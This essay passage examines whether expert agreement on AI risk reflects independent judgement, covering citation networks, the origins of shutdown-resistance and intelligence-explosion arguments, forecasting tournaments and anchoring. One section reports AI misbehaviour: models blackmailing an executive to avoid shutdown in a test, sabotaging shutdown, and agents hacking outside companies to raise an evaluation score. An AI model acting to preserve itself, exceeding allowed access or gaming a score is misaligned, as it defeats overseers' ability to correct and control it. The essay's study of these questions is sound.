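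Greenberg studied one belief, so we can't tell from his work how often a well-founded belief has the same structure. Similar patterns have turned up elsewhere in medicine. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of a lung operation. Their authors cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned the operation received two citations. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* discusses a search for the origin of a claim about physician suicide that found no single primary source.

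Nobody seems to have built a network of this kind for a claim about AI risk. An investigator could collect every published statement that advanced AI will resist being switched off, then check whether each cited source contains an argument, an experiment or only another citation. The results would have to be interpreted differently from Greenberg's, because most early texts on AI risk contain arguments instead of data. Readers can check an argument without running an experiment, whereas a doctor who cites a biopsy study has to trust the laboratory. A consensus based on a few arguments is therefore less fragile than one based on a few biopsies, provided that readers do check the arguments.

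### The most travelled route

Networks with thousands of papers contain too many chains of citations for anyone to read, so analysts often use main path analysis to find the most important one. Its first users traced the advances that led to the discovery of the structure of DNA, according to *Order in Innovation* (2023). For each citation, the analyst counts how many chains from the earliest paper to the latest pass through it. If two chains lead from the earliest paper to the cited paper, and two lead from the citing paper to the latest one, the count is 2 × 2 = 4. The main path is the chain whose citations have the highest total count.

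Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on artificial networks and on more than twenty real ones. They found that simply taking the route with the most steps gave similar results, and that any single route leaves out many papers of about equal importance. They recommend looking at every paper on any of the longest routes.

The method has a worse flaw as a test of whether an argument had one origin or several. The version that Price and Evans study requires a network with a single starting point, so it will produce one line of descent for AI risk even if five authors had the idea separately.

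### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Scholars who edit ancient texts have long had to work out which scribe copied from which. If two manuscripts both have the right word, the scribes may have found it in different places. If both have the same strange mistake, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this reasoning into a statistical test for databases. Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

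| Computer scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley (wrong) | MIT | MIT | MS (wrong) |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc (wrong) | UWisc (wrong) | UWisc (wrong) |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T (wrong) | BEA (wrong) | BEA (wrong) | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW (wrong) | UW (wrong) | UW (wrong) |

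A majority vote gets three of the five wrong, because sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3. Sources 1 and 2 also agree three times, but only on correct answers, which gives little reason to suspect copying. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share three mistakes.

The test needs three quantities. Let ε be the chance that an independent source gets an answer wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. The odds that one source copied from the other are then multiplied by

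(cn + ε − cε) ÷ ε for each wrong answer they share,

(1 − ε + cε) ÷ (1 − ε) for each right answer they share, and

1 − c for each answer on which they differ.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.5, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 25.5, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by 1.125. If two sources agree on eight questions out of ten and the initial probability of copying is 10%, that probability falls to about 7% when all eight shared answers are right but rises to 97% when two of them are wrong.

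The test doesn't show who copied whom, but Dong and colleagues suggest that a source is probably the copier if it is much more or less accurate on the shared answers than it is overall. The test also requires knowing the right answers. Dong and colleagues instead estimate the truth and the copying in turn until both estimates stop changing. This works when sources answer many questions, but experts on AI risk are mostly answering one. A yes-or-no question also allows only one wrong answer, which cuts the factor for a shared mistake from 25.5 to 3.

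Small factual errors are more useful than opinions for tracing influence among writers on AI risk. Field's abstract, for example, misstates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. A writer who repeats the error almost certainly took it from the abstract, or from someone else who did. Misquotations and wrong dates could be used the same way, although a person who copies a statistic may still have independently formed the opinion it supports.

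### The machine that improves itself

One of the main arguments for worry is that a machine able to improve itself could quickly outstrip us. The idea that machines could outstrip us is older than this argument. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture given in Manchester in about 1951, Turing said that once machines began to think they would soon surpass people, and that we should at some stage expect them to take control. He credited the idea of a takeover to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. Butler had already worried about the evolution of machines in an essay from the 1860s, which the blog Rough Type reprints.

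The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes him as saying that "the catastrophe […] of the dominance of the machine" comes nearer as machines become more capable. The omitted words credit Butler with foreseeing it. Turing and Wiener had also met. These two founders of computing therefore don't count as independent sources of the bare claim that machines might take over.

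Neither of them gave the reason that later writers rely on. Turing thought that machines would sharpen their wits by talking to each other. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a different mechanism in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had given talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

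Good was the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, so he may have discussed thinking machines with Turing long before either published on them. Any influence from such conversations would not appear in citations.

Later writers clearly drew on Good. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes his passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with it. Bostrom quotes it in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Bookmate excerpts, and suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the idea's essentials. Their agreement on the mechanism shouldn't count as three independent discoveries, even if each examined Good's reasoning carefully before accepting it.

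Good went on to say that the machine would be our last invention, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge and Bostrom quote this condition, but Yudkowsky and the website organism.earth stop just before it. Two writers who cut the sentence at the same point may have copied a shortened version, but anyone short of space might cut it there, so the shared omission is weak evidence of copying.

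Good's readers did not adopt all of his opinions. He wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Yudkowsky recommends nearly the opposite.

### Reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown

Another argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so a robot that understands its situation has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. More money, energy or computing power would also help with most goals.

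The standard founding text is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom cited Omohundro in 2012 and named the thesis "instrumental convergence". Transformer credits a philosophy paper Bostrom wrote in 2003 with popularising a related example, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at everyone's expense.

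In Field's survey, about half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most knew the technical term by name only or not at all. This is weak evidence that they found the argument for themselves, because the questionnaire stated the conclusion and asked whether they agreed, and it is much easier to recognise a plausible idea than to discover it. They may also have met the idea under another name, or in a film. To test for independent discovery, researchers would have to ask people who haven't read the literature an open question, such as what a very capable system with a harmless goal might do, and count how many mention resisting shutdown.

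An argument's origin matters less when the argument can be proved. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, for most goals it is best to keep more options open, which usually includes staying switched on. Turner came from the community of AI safety researchers, but a mathematician who distrusts that community can check the proof. How well the simplified environments represent real AI systems is still a matter of judgement, and readers of the proof may all rely on the same intuition to make it.

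### A goal other than the one intended

The remaining argument is that a system may pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, using the example of a machine that plays war games. If the rules for victory don't match what a country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. He compared this danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop.

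In a LessWrong post on *Norbert Wiener's paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”*, a member was struck by how closely passages from it matched themes the forum had discussed. The surprise suggests that at least this reader had met the themes without reading Wiener. That is some evidence that the forum developed them independently, but its leading writers might have absorbed Wiener's ideas through the many authors he influenced. Stuart Russell's link to Wiener is direct, because he quotes the paper when he presents the problem.

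Better evidence comes from people who weren't thinking about dangerous machines. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, about organisations whose incentives encourage the wrong behaviour. Engineers have also run into the problem by accident, which can happen whether or not they have read Wiener. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

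This argument is therefore the most likely of the three to have several independent sources. It also establishes the least on its own, because a system can exploit its reward without threatening anyone, as the boat did by going in circles. The case for extinction also needs the other two arguments and the premise that people will fail to correct the system in time. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much to combine these claims into one case. Suppose a thousand engineers have each seen a system exploit its reward, but accept the step from there to extinction because Bostrom made it. They provide a thousand observations of reward exploitation, but their agreement that it leads to extinction adds little evidence beyond Bostrom's own judgment.

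### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Both began to voice alarm about AI publicly in 2023. People who worry about AI often cite them as independent support, because both had built distinguished careers outside AI safety.

Hinton left Google that spring and told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He told MIT Technology Review that he had changed his mind because language models knew far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and because identical copies of a model could instantly share what each had learned. This comparison came from his own research on how brains and computers learn, not from Good, Omohundro or Bostrom.

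Other parts of his case do resemble theirs. In the same interview he suggested that a machine might adopt the subgoals of getting more energy and making copies of itself, which is close to Omohundro's argument. He had certainly met people who made such arguments. A 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom describes Hinton telling him that he expected no human-level AI before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people.

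Bengio gives a similar account. He told US senators in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He has attributed the change largely to ChatGPT and its successors, and has written about how hard it was to accept that his own work might do harm. He too already knew the arguments, having taken part in a 2019 online exchange in which Russell and the AI researcher Yann LeCun debated whether machines would try to preserve themselves.

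Bengio's May 2023 essay on how "rogue AI" might arise cites Bostrom. According to People of Color in Tech (2023), the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru took this as a sign that Bengio had fully aligned himself with an ideology. The citation shows that Bengio had read Bostrom or knew of the work, but it can't show that Bostrom convinced him. Bengio had known the argument for years without being alarmed by it, which suggests that Bostrom did not.

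Both men changed their view of how soon AI might surpass people because of what new systems could do. They were unusually well placed to judge that for themselves. Their opinion that AI would be dangerous once it surpassed people may owe more to earlier writers. Their testimony therefore deserves more weight as independent evidence about timing than about danger.

Hinton and Bengio are also not fully independent of each other. They are old collaborators who reacted to the same products within a few months. If ChatGPT gave a misleading impression of how close human-level AI was, it probably misled both. LeCun shared the Turing Award with them, had much the same training and saw the same systems, but remained unworried, so their common background evidently didn't determine their conclusions.

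### From texts to experiments

Since 2023, researchers worried about AI risk have relied less on the founding texts and more on tests of existing models. In June 2025, Anthropic reported a test that gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

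The same year, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

The OpenAI agents that hacked into outside companies in July 2026 went further. They were pursuing a higher evaluation score, which fits Wiener's war-game example well.

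These results are new evidence in the sense that the Palisade test could have come out differently, whereas Omohundro's argument would be the same whether or not AI systems ever resisted shutdown. But the test is a single source of evidence, however many experts cite it. If a result justifies doubling the odds that AI is dangerous, a listener who doubles them once for each of ten experts who cite it will multiply the odds by 1,024 rather than by 2.

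The old texts can also influence experiments. Researchers who have read Omohundro know to test for resistance to shutdown, but they may see self-preservation in behaviour that has another cause. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the shutdown results, they found that resistance disappeared in the models they tried once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that unclear instructions had caused the resistance. Nanda rejected the self-preservation interpretation even though he puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which is a good sign of independent judgement.

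AI models are also trained on the founding texts, along with decades of other stories and essays in which machines resist shutdown, and a model may resist shutdown because it is imitating them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested this by training models on different amounts of writing about AI. Models behaved worse when given extra documents about misbehaving AI and better when given extra documents about well-behaved AI. A model that learned to resist shutdown from such writing could still be dangerous, but its behaviour would be poor evidence for Omohundro's claim that such drives arise from almost any goal, because the claim itself would have helped to produce the behaviour.

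Similar results from several companies' models are not separate confirmations, because the companies train their models on much of the same text. A stronger test would use models whose training data contain nothing about AI.

### Where the sceptical arguments come from

Sceptical arguments also have older sources. The idea that machines can do only what we tell them goes back at least to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could not originate anything. Turing answered her in 1950, and Wiener argued in 1960 that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", as Wang recounts. A related modern belief is that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 37% of Field's respondents agreed with it.

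A more recent and traceable claim is that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, so machines would lack it unless someone built it in. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, which led to the exchange Bengio joined. Another common objection, which 42% agreed with in Field's survey, is that human-level AI is too far off to worry about. Many people could reach that view independently by watching AI systems fail. But the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared the worry in 2015 to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, and a sceptic who mentions Mars probably got the comparison from him, directly or indirectly.

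Interviews could help tell these cases apart. In 2022 Vael Gates put the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers and recorded their replies. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews and turned the top nine into survey statements. The interviewees had to produce their objections unprompted, so the transcripts are better evidence of separate thinking than survey answers. An investigator could search them for distinctive examples such as Ng's and ask each speaker where the objection came from. Nobody seems to have done this for either sceptics or people worried about AI risk.

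### The charge of a single ideological lineage

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the project of building human-level AI and the worry about it to one family of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, they argue that the project's values descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that the movement's attitudes survive in the systems people build today, which harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" helps companies evade accountability.

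Parts of the genealogy are well supported. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s, so they were exchanging ideas with the same small group before either wrote his best-known work. Many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to these ideologies, according to the digest. The genealogy also omits some earlier sources. Butler's essay appeared about a century before the transhumanist movement, which the digest dates to the late 1980s, and Turing and Wiener also wrote well before the movement began.

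In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may accept the argument about AI risk and reject transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who believes AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

Brennan is right that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Good's reasoning about self-improving machines, for example, is sound or unsound regardless of who first wrote it down. Origins matter for the narrower question of how many separate judgements support an opinion.

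The lineage is also a poor predictor of who worries about AI. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it will cost lives, share many of the assumptions that Torres and Gebru describe. Torres similarly sees the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future as more or less identical. They all believe that AI will transform the world and that intelligence descended from ours could spread through space. If that belief is wrong, Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both wrong about how much is at stake, and their public disagreement would not reveal the error.

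## Can shared error be measured from the experts' own estimates?

Experts who disagree publicly can still share a mistake, and events can reveal it. Once a question is resolved, an investigator can subtract the answer from each expert's estimate and check whether the experts' errors are correlated. Unlike co-authorship or shared reading, this comparison measures error correlation directly.

For two experts with errors e₁ and e₂ on each of several questions, the calculation is:

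ρ = Σ(e₁ × e₂) ÷ √(Σe₁² × Σe₂²)

The investigator repeats the calculation for every pair of experts, then averages the results separately for pairs of worried experts, pairs of unworried experts and mixed pairs. High averages within each camp and a low average for mixed pairs would mean that each camp has its own shared mistakes. A high average for mixed pairs would mean that the camps share mistakes despite their disagreement.

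Suppose four people forecast the best score that any AI system will reach on each of four tests. These are their errors in percentage points, where −12 means that the forecast was 12 points too low:

| Test | Ada | Ben | Cho | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −8 | +12 | +8 |
| 2 | −8 | −8 | −8 | +12 |
| 3 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −8 |
| 4 | −8 | −12 | +8 | −12 |
| Average error | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

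All four experts are equally inaccurate, with an average squared error of 104. Cho's and Dee's errors are scattered, so averaging their forecasts halves the squared error to 52, as it would for two independent experts. Ada and Ben share a bias, so averaging their forecasts only reduces the squared error to 102. The formula gives a correlation of 0 for Cho and Dee and 0.96 for Ada and Ben.

The correlation function in a spreadsheet would give 0 for both pairs. It first subtracts each person's average error, which removes the 10 points that Ada and Ben have in common. An investigator who used it on AI forecasts could call a group independent even though all its members expected far too little progress, or all expected far too much.

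A high correlation between experts' errors doesn't prove that the experts influenced each other. Two people who independently give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors however it lands. For someone who only wants to predict the outcome, the full correlation matters, whatever its cause. But an investigator who wants to attribute it to shared training or reading has to allow for surprises that nobody could have foreseen.

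### Panels with known answers

Risk analysts at Delft University of Technology have long included questions with known answers in their surveys of experts to check how reliable the experts are. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used the answers from 28 panels to look for dependence. They recorded only whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the true value.

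They give full details for eight experts who answered 23 such questions in a European and American study of how material disperses. The correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 and averaged about 0.55. On 10 of the 23 questions, all eight experts erred in the same direction. If their errors had been independent, and each expert had still overestimated as often as they did, this would be expected on fewer than one question. With a correlation of 0.55, the formula for the effective number of experts reduces the eight to about 1.65, though this is rough because the correlation covers only the direction of their errors.

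Even this may understate what the eight had in common. Kallen and Cooke used the ordinary correlation, which ignores average error, so their results don't reflect that all eight guessed too low more often than too high. If an expert always guesses too low, or always too high, the method can't measure that expert's correlation with anyone, so it would produce no correlations for a panel that always guessed too low.

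Kallen and Cooke then tested whether each panel's pattern of high and low answers could have arisen if its members erred independently. They rejected independence in 12 of the 26 panels with a result, and remarked that this was perhaps weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. They also noticed that the panels that failed this test tended to have many test questions. Of the 11 panels with at least 19 questions, 10 failed, compared with 2 of the 15 with fewer. Most of the panels that passed probably had too few questions for dependence to show, so the true share of such panels with dependent errors is likely higher than 12 in 26.

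Correcting for dependence proved harder than finding it. Kallen and Cooke tried a method that combines the experts' estimates using their average correlation, and scored how well the resulting probabilities matched the true values. In the dispersion study, this method scored 0.0001, while weighting every expert equally scored 0.15. In a study of five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, and whose average correlation was 0.32, the method scored 0.02 and equal weighting scored 0.12. The method assumes that every pair of experts is equally dependent, which was plainly untrue of the dispersion panel.

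### What AI forecasters got wrong

The most useful record for AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a summary the Institute wrote with Bridget Williams. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* discusses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The AI forecasts included scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the date when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

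| What happened | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

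The two groups erred in the same direction on all six questions, and the experts expected more progress than the other group each time. As a result, the experts were less wrong about AI but more wrong about the climate. General optimism about technology would explain both results, so the experts' greater accuracy on AI doesn't prove that they understood it better. However, the Institute chose these examples as surprises, and the other resolved questions may look different. Over the whole set, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

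The Institute's summary reports accuracy and typical forecasts but no correlations between individual forecasters' errors. It does report that the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This suggests that the errors were not all shared, because pooling could not have helped if everyone had made the same mistakes. The median still did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

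Anyone with the individual forecasts could calculate the correlations, but they would be imprecise. With 38 questions, two unrelated forecasters would typically show a correlation about 0.16 above or below zero by chance. This imprecision matters because a true correlation of just 0.1 is enough to make any number of experts no more informative than ten independent ones. Averaging over the 14,196 pairs formed by the 169 participants helps only to a limited extent, because every pair faced the same 38 questions. Several of those questions were also related, since one unexpected improvement in language models could raise scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading together.

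The correlation between forecasts also depends on when they were made. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and finally joined a mixed group. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion. The first forecasts would show how dependent the participants already were on one another. Any further correlation in the later forecasts would be partly due to the tournament itself.

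Forecasters in other contests have also tended to expect too little progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. So an error that both groups share at first need not last once they see results.

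The Institute's standing panel includes over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by only about three problems.

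In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. More than seven months of the year remained, so all three groups' forecasts will probably prove too low. Their close agreement was no sign of accuracy, and may only mean that they all started from the same 1.5 hours and expected it to roughly double.

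Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters also both raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Both groups had seen the same nine months of AI news, so shared evidence could explain the growing agreement without persuasion.

People who are more worried about AI have not all made the same error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed forecasts from 421 people, three quarters of whom thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad consequences. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for two of five tests, too high for one, and too low for the other two. They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of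 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control, clearly predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated its pace.

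Superforecasters and most experts therefore shared an error about how fast AI would improve that some of the most worried forecasters avoided. This counts against the idea that everyone in the debate makes the same mistakes about AI progress. It also means that superforecasters' agreement with one another about the near future should count for less, at least on AI test scores.

### Eight weeks of argument

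If experts disagree because they have different evidence, their estimates should move closer together once they share it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The worried participants were all domain experts, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

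| | Median risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group changed its estimates. Arguments don't fully explain even that change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Similarly, in the larger tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, despite four months of incentives to share their best arguments, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

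Participants in the smaller project could summarise the other side's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. By the end, both groups probably had most of the same information and weighed it differently. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and put more trust in arguments with many steps.

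The project can't show how much of the agreement within each group came from a shared starting assumption, because the organisers chose participants for each group who already held its view. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community referred the worried experts.

Participants looked for near-term developments that would change their minds about the risk. In both groups, one of the most informative was whether their peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is most likely because a respected colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new information had emerged. Updating for that reason would be sensible, but an observer should not count each such change of mind as a separate discovery.

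### Four estimates of 5%

People's estimates can also converge because they have all seen the same number, which psychologists call anchoring. The tournament's background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates or surveys of the risk. Four gave 5%, and the other three gave 0.05%, 10%, and a range from 0 to 10%. Experts in the tournament later gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100.

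Repeated round numbers are weak evidence of copying, because people asked for a small probability have few round numbers to choose from. If seven people independently picked one of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% at random, at least four would give the same answer about one time in six.

Experts could also reach the same figure because they share a method. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, Joseph Carlsmith breaks the route to catastrophe into six steps, estimates the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplies them. He originally arrived at about 5% by 2070 and later raised this to more than 10%. Someone who assigns 60% to every step will get 4.7%. One tournament participant suspected that such chains tend to produce answers near 5% because people drift towards middling probabilities at each step, and guessed that about an eighth of their group had reused Carlsmith's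 chain with their own numbers.

Carlsmith's reviewers considered the same six-step chain, but their published estimates ran from far below 1% to well over half, which is evidence that the chain doesn't dictate the answer. If any of them gave matching figures, that could reflect anchoring on Carlsmith's number, but the spread shows that his number did not keep the group's estimates close together. The reviewers may still share any mistake in the chain itself, such as the omission of a route to catastrophe.

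The superforecasters' estimates are also evidence against the idea that the reading list simply anchored the experts' estimates. The superforecasters had the same list, but their median estimate for extinction was 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure. Either the list had little effect or the two groups responded to it differently. The groups also differed in background, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may have held views close to the listed figures before they saw the list.

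The wording of a question can change the estimates of people who have not thought about the subject. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another version that had a different format and examples. To test how susceptible experts are to the same influence, a researcher could give some of them a list of estimates centred on 0.1%, others a list centred on 30%, and the rest no list. If the three groups gave similar answers, it would be much harder to dismiss the experts' agreement as anchoring.

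### Panels that see their own answers

Delphi studies show participants the group's answers on purpose. Suppose ten experts make independent estimates that are typically 10 points off. They then see the average, and each moves halfway towards it. The average stays the same, so the group has lost no accuracy, and most individuals have become more accurate. But the spread of their answers has halved, and their errors now have a correlation of 0.23.

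A reader may mistakenly take the narrower spread as a sign of greater certainty. Someone who saw only the final answers and assumed they were independent would expect the average to be off by about 1.6 points, but it is typically off by 3.2.

Feedback does reduce the group's accuracy if some members have too much influence. If the ten experts all moved halfway towards one persuasive colleague instead of the average, the typical error of the group's average would rise from 3.2 points to 5.7, about the same as for three independent experts. A Delphi study that shows only anonymous summaries limits this more than an open discussion does, but one member's especially convincing comment could still have the same effect.

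MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study of 272 experts, reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five of the 24 risks and above 5% for all of them, even if organisations made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. To judge how far the experts converged on these figures, a reader would need the answers they gave before seeing anyone else's. The 24 figures are also not independent, because the same people judged every risk and one assumption about how fast AI will advance could have raised them all.

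### Asking experts to predict one another

A method Asa Palley and Jack Soll published in 2019 can help separate what all the experts know from what only individual experts know. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates.

Suppose a large panel estimates how many serious AI accidents will occur next year, and the true answer is 20. Every expert has read the same report, which suggests 10. Each also has private experience, which varies but points to 20 on average. If they give the report and their experience equal weight, their average estimate will be 15. This is too low because every expert has counted the report, giving a single source half the weight in the panel's average.

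Each expert predicts the others' answers by assuming that the others have read the report too and using their own estimate as the best guess at what the others' private experience suggests. The average prediction is then 12.5, halfway between the report's 10 and the panel's average estimate of 15. The panel's average is 2.5 higher than its members expected because the group's private experience differs from the report by more than any one member could tell. In the simplest version of the correction, the analyst raises the average by another 2.5, to 17.5.

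The answers also show how much weight the experts gave to the report. In this example, an expert whose own estimate is 4 higher than a colleague's predicts an average only 2 higher, so half the weight is on private experience. The analyst can then make the full correction, to 20.

The correction depends on experts predicting one another sensibly. Worried experts who mostly talk to other worried experts may overestimate how common their view is, which would make the shared information look smaller. The method also can't remove a mistake common to everyone's private experience. If all the experts had worked with the same misleading AI system, their experience would point to the same wrong answer, and the correction would move the average towards it.

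The 2022 tournament may already have collected the necessary data on extinction. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Comparing those predictions with the participants' own estimates would give a first indication of how much of each group's opinion came from common sources. The reward complicates this comparison because participants who spent months working out what others thought may have adjusted their own views to match.

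A member's own probability is easy to confuse with their prediction of the panel's view. The Institute's standing panel once asked members to predict how the panel would judge a question about AI progress, and the Institute at first reported the results as if they were the members' own probabilities. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected the report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. In 2026 the panel put an 80% chance on most of its members agreeing by 2100 that human-level AI exists, which is also a prediction about the panel. To apply Palley and Soll's method, the Institute would also need to ask members for the probability that they themselves will agree.

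### From test scores to extinction

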